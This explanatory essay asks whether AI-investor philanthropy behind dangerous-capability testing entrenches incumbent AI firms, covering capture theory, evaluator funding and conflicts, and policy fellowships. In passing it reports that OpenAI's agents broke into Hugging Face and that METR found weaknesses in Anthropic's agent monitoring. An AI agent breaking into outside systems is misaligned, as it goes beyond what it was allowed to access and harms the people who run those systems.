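# Do dangerous-capability testing regimes funded by AI investors entrench incumbent AI firms?

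## The argument and the terms it depends on

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could carry out severe harm, such as a biological or cyber attack, or give serious help to someone attempting it. AI companies test their own models, and government institutes and a few independent organizations also run evaluations. Some of the donors who fund the independent work hold, or have held, stakes in the companies that make the models. Critics see a conflict of interest. They argue that these donors favor testing and voluntary frameworks (safety commitments that a company adopts or signs without being legally required to) because the largest AI firms can tolerate them, and that this entrenches those firms. Entrenchment means a lasting advantage over actual or potential rivals that comes from a rule or institution rather than from a better product. Incumbents are firms already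 established at the frontier of AI development, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

People with very different worries make some form of this charge. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, object that current plans for outside evaluation center on catastrophic risk, which puts the developers' agenda ahead of harms that are already common. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, reports that in October 2025 the White House adviser David Sacks and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, separately alleged that some safety advocates serve themselves or billionaire backers. A writer who fears human extinction from superintelligent AI complains in an online post, *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, that the safety community's flagship project ended up helping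 the AI corporations.

### What a test involves and what can follow from it

For example, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a test of whether a model can attack a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". The model is given access to the network and must complete 32 steps in sequence, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had ever done so. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended system. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new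 AISI tests* that by mid-May a newer version was succeeding in 6 of 10 attempts.

Based on what it had already seen of the model, Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan a general release of Mythos Preview. It gave access to a group of partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. In October it opened a wider program in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access. Another company might have acted differently on a similar score. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI relays the skeptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks but was launched differently.

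*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists dangerous capabilities besides cyberattack: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, manipulation, deception, AI research and the capacity to act without human control. It also warns that current tests cannot rule out a harmful capability, because the worst behavior testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. Finding a harmful capability is therefore more informative than failing to find one.

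Pre-deployment testing is any evaluation of a model before its release, whoever does it. A third-party evaluator is an organization other than the developer that tests the developer's models or reviews its safety claims; METR and Apollo Research are the best-known independent ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines the term more narrowly, counting contractors hired by a developer as second parties and only evaluators without commercial ties as third parties. Even these third parties need the developer's cooperation. Kalkar and colleagues write that frontier companies now largely control what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays and what the public learns. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's safety framework promises outside evaluation only when the company judges that a release warrants deeper testing. Law has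 begun to narrow that discretion. In July 2026, Illinois enacted a statute that will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028.

### The remedies that critics prefer

Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm caused, is one of three alternatives to testing that recur in the criticism. It does not require anyone to foresee the danger and write a test for it, but courts can enforce it only after someone has been hurt and has proved the cause.

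A present-harms audit examines a deployed AI system for harms such as discrimination, privacy loss or unsafe advice. The setting matters more than the model. Kalkar and colleagues describe a model that one office uses to screen job applicants and another uses to draft emails. In their example, only the hiring use may warrant an independent evaluation. A bioweapons test before release would not show whether either use causes these harms.

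A structural remedy, such as a break-up, a merger ban or a publicly owned competitor, changes who owns or controls a market. It bears more directly on incumbency than the other two alternatives do.

### The argument in four steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is this:

1. Investor-donors pay for much of the independent testing of AI models.
2. Their money and advocacy favor testing and voluntary frameworks over liability, present-harms audits and structural remedies.
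3. Testing regimes and voluntary frameworks burden rivals more than incumbents, or else displace stricter rules.
4. Therefore they entrench incumbents.

The premise about payment can, at least in principle, be checked against funding records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the funding of AI assessment organizations as a mix of philanthropy and payments from the AI companies, which leaves open how much of the philanthropy comes from people with stakes in those companies. The premise about what the money favors is harder to establish because it compares testing with alternatives such as liability. A donor can fund testing without opposing liability, so critics have to show that the donor passed over the alternatives or worked against them, or that the money drew legislators' attention away from them.

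Neither of those premises is about markets. If testing rules hold back rivals, they do so no matter who paid for the tests, and the donors' role only helps to explain how the rules came about. Investor-donors could also dominate the funding while the resulting rules leave competition untouched. The newsletter essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs* shows how easily complaints about funding and entrenchment can be confused. It compares an AI investor who funds an evaluator to a drug company's early investor who funds the institute that evaluates the drug, and concludes that "The arrangement is the problem, not the output." That argument can support disclosure rules by itself, but it is incomplete as a case that incumbents gain a lasting advantage, because entrenchment is a claim about output.

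### Two versions that pull apart

The premise about burdens and displacement contains two arguments, and evidence for one tends to count against the other.

In the cost version of the argument, testing rules entrench incumbents because a company with large revenues can absorb compliance costs more easily than a start-up can. In the substitution version, testing and voluntary frameworks entrench incumbents by taking the place of stricter remedies. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) supplies material for the substitution version by examining how companies can use evaluations, alignment techniques and open-source releases to redirect regulators' attention.

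The cost version of the argument requires the tests to be burdensome, while the substitution version requires them to be weak, at least compared with whatever they replaced. One regime cannot easily be both for the same firms. Anthropic, an incumbent with an obvious interest in the matter, described the same dilemma two years before the current laws. Its *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) said that a testing regime that is easy to administer but measures safety badly may achieve nothing of substance, while one that measures safety well but is hard to administer would favor companies with greater resources. Anthropic proposed a small set of mandatory tests for only the most computationally intensive systems. It also argued that testing capacity outside the large companies would reduce the risk of capture, though that depends a good deal on who pays for the capacity.

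Carpenter and Moss (2014) draw a similar distinction in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. In entry-barrier capture, regulators favor incumbents over entrants. In corrosive capture, organized firms make regulation weaker than lawmakers intended or the public interest would warrant. They think corrosive capture accounts for most of the recent alarm in other industries. It also seems to them easier to organize, because businesses of every size can unite behind lower costs, whereas an entry barrier sets some firms against others.

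That last point reveals a gap in the substitution version. Weak rules benefit every company they cover, including newcomers, so they entrench incumbents only if the stricter remedy would have hurt incumbents more than their rivals. A break-up clearly would have, since it applies only to large firms. This is much less clear for liability, because damages that Google could pay out of a quarter's profits might put a smaller developer out of business. So even if testing has crowded out liability and left the public worse off, that doesn't show that it has entrenched incumbents.

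### What counts as regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence leads to policy that serves the industry at the public's expense. Political scientists such as Samuel Huntington and Marver Bernstein wrote about the problem in the 1950s. The idea is now most closely associated with the economist George Stigler, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that his article never used the phrase. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler held that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He reasoned that a politically powerful industry would gain more from control over entry than from cash subsidies, which it would have to share with new entrants. He pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline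 to start up since the board's creation in 1938. He also expected regulators to slow the growth of the new firms they did let in.

The cost version of the argument comes from Stigler's claim, which is usually the only part of his article that critics of AI testing cite. But his own figures include a case that favored small firms. When the American government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 percent, because small firms have more influence in politics than in a market. An anniversary essay at ProMarket, an economics publication at the University of Chicago, lists Stigler's "as a rule" sentence first among the article's weaknesses, as an overclaim.

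Later work widened the idea. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviewed theories of how industry influences regulators, including through the revolving door between agencies and companies, informational lobbying, and coercive pressure. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, cite that review for the point that capture requires industry influence in the policy process. They define capture as a policy outcome that contravenes the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. This excludes bad laws that companies did not influence and good laws that they lobbied for. Under this definition, capture can result from lobbying to weaken a rule or from lobbying for a strict one that shuts out competitors.

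Wei and colleagues then asked AI policy experts what capture would look like in the United States. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and foundation grantmakers. They did not approach anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI. Most interviewees feared rules that were too weak, or no rules. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, the shifting of duties from developers onto the businesses that deploy their models, and reliance on self-regulation. Some worried that rules would overemphasize certain goals and neglect particular rights or interests, and some worried about lax enforcement. Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews named agenda-setting as a channel of influence. Their examples included Anthropic's scaling policy and the voluntary commitments companies made at the White House in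 2023. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

Only three interviewees discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition. One thought companies were not yet seeking regulatory moats because they had yet to commercialize their products successfully. Another thought it made no sense to talk about using regulation to keep newcomers out when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. The point about commercialization has become much less convincing than the point about training costs. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which 91 percent of North American respondents said their organizations use AI in at least one business function.

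On this evidence, the experts' idea of capture was much closer to the substitution version than to the cost version. But the sample was small and not random, and it predates the testing laws of 2026. Most of the interviewees also did not believe that American AI policy was captured at the time. One former congressional staffer described a case in which both versions could be true: large companies might want the law to codify what they already do. Such a rule would be weak for them, since it would add no new expense, but costly for competitors forced up to the same level. It would affect only the competitors it covers, and a statute limited to large frontier developers leaves out the smallest ones until they grow.

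### Motive and effect

A rule can entrench incumbents even if nobody intends it to. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes the economist Sam Peltzman's observation that the American requirement to prove new drugs safe and effective imposes costs that large firms handle far better than small innovators. Peltzman also observes that the bank safety rules of 2010 drove many smaller banks out of business. Both sets of rules may still do good on balance.

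Carpenter and Moss find that researchers who study capture often mistakenly infer intentions from effects. For example, the economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to federal cotton-dust limits once they had complied, and inferred that they now valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or broad public support for the rule would also explain the firms' silence. They also reject arguments from motive alone, quoting the novelist P. D. James: "Every death was a suspicious death if one looked only at motive." They say that a claim of capture must give an account of the public interest that others could dispute, show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry, and show that deliberate action by the industry plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. They concede that such a strict standard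 may leave some real capture undiagnosed.

Evidence that a donor has invested in AI firms goes only a little way towards meeting that standard. It shows a motive, and perhaps a reason to look more closely at the effects of the donations. But a donor who stands to gain from a rule can still be backing a good one. Carpenter and Moss use the term "weak capture" for cases where special interests have reduced the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. A testing law that a self-interested donor promoted and company lobbyists then weakened could still leave the public safer than no law.

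## Who pays for the testing, and what the donors own

AI companies run most of the tests they report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organization that ran it and to that organization's funders. Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and test results. Of the 519 evaluations, developers ran 68 percent themselves. Outside evaluators ran the other 166 or so, and the same few work with several developers. Some of them take money from developers whose models they help to test.

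So investor-donors do not pay for most testing of frontier models. Their money could matter only in the outside third, where the paper gives critics some support. It finds that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources supplies the funding, which is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. But foundations specialize, so any small field that interests only a few of them will look concentrated by that measure. The finding also groups foundations with companies and governments, and critics of investor-donors do not object to government grants.

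The map shows only what evaluators and funders disclose, and some disclose much more than others. Epoch AI lists the amount and date of every donation of $70,000 or more, including $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work. METR names its supporters but does not say how much each one gave. An outsider can therefore estimate how much Epoch AI depends on one funder but cannot do the same for METR. Fuller disclosure might make the funding look more or less concentrated than it does here.

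### The donors and their stakes

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mostly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, and the couple work closely with Coefficient on their giving. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the total so far is about $7 billion across all causes.

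Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) says that in 2025 he transferred his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. This account is second-hand, and it is unclear whether he kept any shares. If the charity still holds the transferred shares, its future budget depends partly on Anthropic's value, so it has a financial interest in the company even though Moskovitz no longer gains personally from those shares. Any Facebook shares he has kept would also give him a stake in a tested company, since Facebook's parent, Meta, develops frontier models.

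Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the same funding round. He is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has made AI safety grants since 2019, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes him as an observer on Anthropic's board. Anthropic's announcement of the round also listed Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures. Four of the larger sources of philanthropic money for AI safety therefore invested in Anthropic in the same year.

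The cryptocurrency exchange FTX was briefly a fifth. It invested $500 million in Anthropic, and its charitable arm gave about $32 million to AI safety projects in 2022 before FTX collapsed. The stake later sold for $884 million, which went towards repaying FTX's customers, according to Fortune (2025).

The table gives rough estimates of each funder's AI safety grants, based mostly on public announcements.

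| Funder | Main source of money | Known stake in a frontier developer | AI safety grants, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Anthropic, from 2021; reportedly moved to charity in 2025 | $400 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | Many donors, whom it advises | Depends on the donor | $60 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | Anthropic, from 2021 | $35 million |
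| Macroscopic Ventures | Its own assets | Anthropic, from 2021 | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | Anthropic, from 2021 (Eric Schmidt) | $10 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its shares in OpenAI | 26 percent of OpenAI | None; about $250 million expected in 2026 |

These investments do not show that the donors fund safety work to protect their shares. Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety research before Anthropic existed, so its early grants cannot have had that purpose. People who worried about AI may have backed a company whose founders shared the worry, but a sincere donor can still have a financial interest in what an evaluator finds.

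The funder's published safeguards deal mainly with its employees. According to the public summary of its conflict-of-interest policy, as it stood in 2025, Open Philanthropy required staff who investigated grants to update a list of their close relationships and financial interests at least once a year. The legal team could then ask for anything from disclosure to full recusal. Employees could not trade in companies on a restricted list. The summary did not mention what Moskovitz and Tuna owned. No published rule covered the main donor's Anthropic holding, which was much larger than the handful of shares a grant investigator would have had to list.

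### What the $336 million paid for

Critics often cite $336 million to show Coefficient's influence. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes this figure first as the sum given to AI safety research since 2017 and later as the sum given to all causes since 2011. The second description is too low by a factor of about twenty, given the $7 billion total. The first matches a tally of Open Philanthropy's public grant records, last updated in January 2025, in which AI safety accounts for about $336 million of $2.8 billion, or 12 percent.

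Even when critics use it correctly, the figure covers grants for all kinds of AI safety work, not just money for evaluators. It includes $11 million over five years to an academic center at Berkeley, $4 million to the Center for AI Safety in 2023, and $2.6 million the same year to EleutherAI for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Another count of the same database gives a better idea of the share for testing. Of $28 million in grants for technical AI safety in 2024, about two-thirds, or $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks. Some of that money paid researchers to build tests rather than run them on unreleased models.

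The $336 million figure is also out of date. Coefficient's public records for 2025 list 226 grants, worth about $400 million, from the two funds that cover AI and other catastrophic risks. Coefficient expected to give around $1 billion in 2026. The figure is therefore far more than evaluators had received by the end of 2024, but it understates how much Coefficient matters to the field now.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that might not be trustworthy, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024 in its tax filings. In November 2025 Coefficient awarded it $36.6 million, more than twelve times what it had spent in 2024. Part of this swing is probably due to accounting, since a multi-year grant can be recorded all at once. But an organization with finances like these has good reason to care what its main funder thinks.

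### Money from inside the companies

The largest donor's money has so far come mostly from Facebook, but much of the new money will come from the companies that evaluators test. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the combined pledges at $37.8 billion in early 2026, assuming each founder owns about 1.8 percent of a company worth $380 billion. In June, Fortune (2026) reported a valuation of $965 billion. If the founders' stakes have not changed, their pledges would be worth about $97 billion at that valuation. The pledge names no recipients, and much of the money may go to causes such as malaria prevention, but even a small fraction would exceed everything that philanthropists now spend on AI safety.

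Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, led the February 2026 revision of Anthropic's safety policy. The revised policy recommends that developers have outside bodies review their safety claims and requires that those bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for potential reviewers. A nonprofit that owns no Anthropic stock may therefore still depend on donors who do.

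OpenAI's case is more direct, because its parent could end up paying organizations that test its models. The OpenAI Foundation holds 26 percent of the company and retains formal authority over it, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, and AI model safety is one of the areas it plans to fund. Companies have also funded research on testing through their trade body, the Frontier Model Forum. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the forum's AI Safety Fund, worth about $10 million, mainly to develop new ways to evaluate models. Tallinn and Schmidt also contributed.

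TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* adds a concern that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If AI shares fund the scrutiny of AI, a crash would shrink that funding just when companies were under the most pressure to cut corners. This is a forecast, and a crash in AI shares would do much less damage to a fund that still relied mainly on money made from Facebook.

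Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," and said Coefficient does not have the same personal stakes as the companies' own foundations and executives. He thinks philanthropy has a natural role here because governments move slowly and companies should not regulate themselves. He said Redwood would not exist without philanthropy. Coefficient has also argued publicly that it should have less influence. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* says other donors could support organizations that Good Ventures is not well placed to fund. New donors would make Coefficient less dominant, but many of the most likely ones work at Anthropic.

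### Four conflicts, and what the evaluators reply

Complaints about evaluators' independence conflate at least four conflicts of interest: the tested company may pay the evaluator, the evaluator's funder may own part of the company, the evaluator may need the company's permission to do its work, and people at the evaluator and the company may be friends, spouses or former colleagues. Answering one of these concerns does not necessarily answer the others.

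METR has the strictest published rule on taking money from AI companies among the evaluators discussed here. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. The rule seems to have tightened over time. In an undated fundraising appeal, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, said it was open to gifts from companies' employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. By March 2026, METR was telling Transformer that it refused money from company executives and from anyone it worked with directly on major risk decisions.

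Other organizations are less strict. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. Transformer found no published policy on gifts from AI company employees at the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, though not all of these organizations test models before release.

METR's rule on donations covers employees but does not mention investors. METR lists support from Schmidt Sciences and from grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and this money comes from two men who invested in Anthropic. METR also receives money from pooled funds such as Longview's. An Anthropic employee could give to a pool that later supported METR, and it isn't obvious that such a gift would count as made at the employee's direction.

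METR has many funders, including The Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. With this many backers, it can risk offending one of them. METR does not name Coefficient among its supporters, although METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. Apollo Research, the other well-known independent evaluator, received $882,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2023.

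SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on their safety practices, is more exposed. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Tallinn is its main funder, an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board, and it publishes no conflict-of-interest policy. Anthropic consistently comes first in SaferAI's ratings of twelve companies. But SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to about 1.7 out of 5, and it publishes its method. The falling score is some evidence that SaferAI does not flatter its funder's investment, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because an investor in Anthropic might care more about the company staying ahead of OpenAI than about its absolute score.

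For the same reason, a stake in an AI firm can make a funder want harsher tests as well as gentler ones. Redwood helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An investor in Anthropic had supplied much of Redwood's funding, so he stood to gain, if anything, from a report that embarrassed OpenAI. Critics who assume that investor-donors want lenient testing overlook this incentive.

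An evaluator that refuses a company's money still needs access to its models. METR says it uses significant free tokens, the units of text that companies use to measure model use and normally charge for. Barnes listed this access among METR's conflicting incentives, and noted that several companies provided it for general research as well as for particular evaluations. Foundations could pay for the tokens needed to test public models, but their money could not secure access to an unreleased model if its developer refused.

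METR first tested GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and said that nobody should call the tests audits. Kalkar and colleagues note reports that developers have limited what evaluators can learn about their models and set extremely short deadlines. Developers also choose who gets access and which results to feature in a system card. Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that alarming results can double as advertising, since a finding that a model is dangerously good at hacking also shows that it is capable. The Frontier Model Forum supports third-party assessment "in appropriate contexts", which leaves open who decides what those contexts are.

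Evaluators have mostly asked for deeper access, but getting it may compromise their independence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues for placing evaluators inside a developer, usually in its offices, with access to systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. METR carried out the first such assessment at Anthropic in March 2026 and found several previously unknown weaknesses in how the company monitors its own AI agents. An outsider with only the public product could hardly have found them. Kalkar and colleagues, however, see the spread of embedded assessment as an early sign of capture, because the evaluator works on the company's terms. Both views may be right. The Anthropic assessment at least shows that an evaluator can work inside a company and still report its weaknesses, although the assessments so far have been short, narrow and small.

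Shared personal and intellectual ties caused the dispute over METR in September 2026. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing evaluators too close to the top AI companies. Critics had singled out people at METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, for their ties to those companies and to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and has long treated AI as a grave risk. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR.

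METR replied that it takes no money from frontier AI companies and that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation had ended. The complaint was not about payment, so the first point does not address it. The second partly answers it, because it means that the investigator's husband was not on the board while she was examining OpenAI's conduct. It does not settle whether she should investigate OpenAI again. AI companies and safety officials replied more broadly that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. They thus conceded that the ties exist and defended them as an unavoidable drawback of using competent evaluators.

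The ties between these organizations are close. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job at Anthropic has influenced Coefficient's grants. Ryan Greenblatt was Redwood's chief scientist when he joined two METR researchers at OpenAI's offices for the Hugging Face investigation, and METR now lists him among its staff. None of this is improper in itself, and nobody hid it. But rules about donations will not make two organizations' opinions fully independent when both draw on the same few people.

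### Ways to remove the conflicts

Illinois will require independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, so who chooses and pays the auditors will soon matter in law. Each of the main proposals addresses some conflicts of interest but leaves or creates others.

One option is for the industry to pay collectively. Tech Policy Press published a plan for an AI Assessment Fund, into which frontier companies would pool money for outside evaluations. The plan cites Enron, the American energy company whose collapse became a lesson in the danger of overseers depending financially on the firms they oversee. The plan also argues that philanthropy is too unpredictable to support a whole field. With a pooled fund, no company could punish an evaluator by hiring a different one. But the companies would still be paying for their own scrutiny. Although they compete on products, they may well agree on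 which tests they would rather not face, and a fund financed by incumbents could favor methods that suit them. A compulsory levy run by a public body would meet much of this objection, but it would require a law.

Governments could do the testing themselves. The British institute and its American counterpart already test some models, and Microsoft signed agreements with both in May 2026, according to *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). A public evaluator doesn't need money from the company or a donor, and a statute could give it a right of access. Berger objects that these institutes have struggled to keep their staff. Public testing can also involve private money. Open Philanthropy reported that the British and American institutes had used benchmarks it paid for when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' giving,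 paid $200,000 for a team at Apart Research to develop measures of manipulation for the European AI Office. Such grants help agencies that lack time and expertise, but they also let donors influence what a public body can measure.

Random assignment would take the choice of evaluator away from the company. A regulator would keep a list of qualified evaluators and draw one for each model, so that no evaluator could win repeat business by being agreeable. This would work best with a fixed fee paid from a common fund. But the list would be very short. According to the conference paper, the same few outside evaluators recur across developers, and a specialist in biological weapons cannot stand in for a specialist in cyberattacks. If most of the evaluators on the list share a funder, random assignment also would not remove the conflict of interest created by that funder's investments.

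Disclosure of ownership is cheaper and could start at once. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that every evaluation come with a statement of who carried it out, what access they had and how they protected its integrity. According to the paper's acknowledgments, two of its authors received stipends from MATS, a training program that Open Philanthropy has funded. A useful rule would trace funding at least that far back and require large donors to state their holdings in AI companies, which would clear up the uncertainty over Moskovitz's shares. The usual objection is that disclosure does not remove a conflict of interest. Karnofsky's marriage and employment are public knowledge, and that has not satisfied the critics. Readers may also discount sound work because of a distant donor.

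A licensing system could require evaluators to be independent. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, look for criteria to decide whether governments, companies or outside organizations should develop a given evaluation, and they count conflicts of interest and the skill required among the main difficulties. A licensing body would face the same difficulties. It could borrow the minimum conditions that the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has published, which cover access to models, payment that depends on results, and recusal (*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, 2026). A recusal rule is the only proposal here that deals directly with personal ties. But licensing can protect incumbent evaluators, especially if they write the criteria, much as testing rules might protect incumbent developers. A rule against any past employment, friendship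 or shared donor would also disqualify many of the people who know how to test a frontier model, while a rule loose enough to admit them would allow most of the ties that critics complain about.

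## Whether the donors' money favors testing over other remedies

Much of the evidence critics cite to argue that investor-donors prefer testing to other remedies is about influence in Washington. The best-known account of that influence is a 2023 Politico investigation.

### The fellows in Washington

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. The first group of fellows cost nearly $3 million. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led the majority leader's work on AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity.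 Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

This was legal under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows in government, and other organizations run similar programs. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, or draft laws that could benefit its backers. David Skaggs, a former congressman and longtime chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that paying through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask the money's origin. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk and did not direct fellows to particular offices. But in an August 2022 document, Open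 Philanthropy had written that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it did not expect any particular worldview.

The evidence linking the money to a specific policy concerns think tanks more than fellows. In April 2023, Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI. That month a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, emailed a plan for licensing AI developers to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations set up by eBay's founder. Alstott wrote that he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staffers, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said that he wanted it private because it was unfinished, and that no funder influences RAND's conclusions. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, also recommended licensing to a House committee. He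 had recently joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as what RAND called a "financially disinterested trustee."

Politico documented that Open Philanthropy's grantees promoted licensing and that its fellows worked in offices writing AI bills. It did not show that a fellow wrote a provision to help an AI company. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan.

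Licensing also fits poorly with critics' claim that donors prefer rules the big companies can live with. A license to develop advanced AI is a much heavier requirement than a test. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, opposed it for that reason, predicting that only some companies could cope and that their monopolies would grow. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, argued the opposite, that rules for frontier models would put special costs on companies with vast resources and leave start-ups and independent researchers alone. Whoever is right about the effect, Moskovitz's shares do not explain his grantees' support for licensing very well. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested, had come out against licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners."

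OpenAI fits the critics' account better in one respect, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to require licenses. But Open Philanthropy's $30 million for OpenAI in 2017 was a grant and bought no shares. Altman had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, in 2016. That investment might make Moskovitz think well of Altman, but it would not let him profit from OpenAI's success.

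The complaint in the investigation that bears most directly on other remedies came from Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. He said Congress might have only one chance to act on AI before it lost interest, and he feared that talk of catastrophe would use up that chance. RAND's spokesman answered that analysts can discuss catastrophic risks and other harms at the same time. Neither man could show what Congress would have done without the talk of catastrophe. Congress did not enact the licensing plan, but in 2025 it passed a law against a present harm, the Take It Down Act, which covers sexual images published without consent, including those made with AI.

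The Washington Examiner later reported on documents, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, showing that Matheny, while serving in the Biden White House in 2021 and 2022, brought in Benjamin Buchanan from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown think tank that Matheny had founded. Open Philanthropy gave the center $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of its funding. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it every month, so his pay came from public funds, unlike that of the Horizon fellows. Senator Ted Cruz had alleged in 2024 that such hires let large AI companies pursue an "anti-competitive agenda" from inside the administration. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

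Buchanan's best-known policy was the restriction on selling advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. The restriction may well help American AI companies against Chinese ones, but it has little to do with the choice between testing and liability. Anthropic's later support also does not show that its investor arranged the policy.

### Grants and stated priorities

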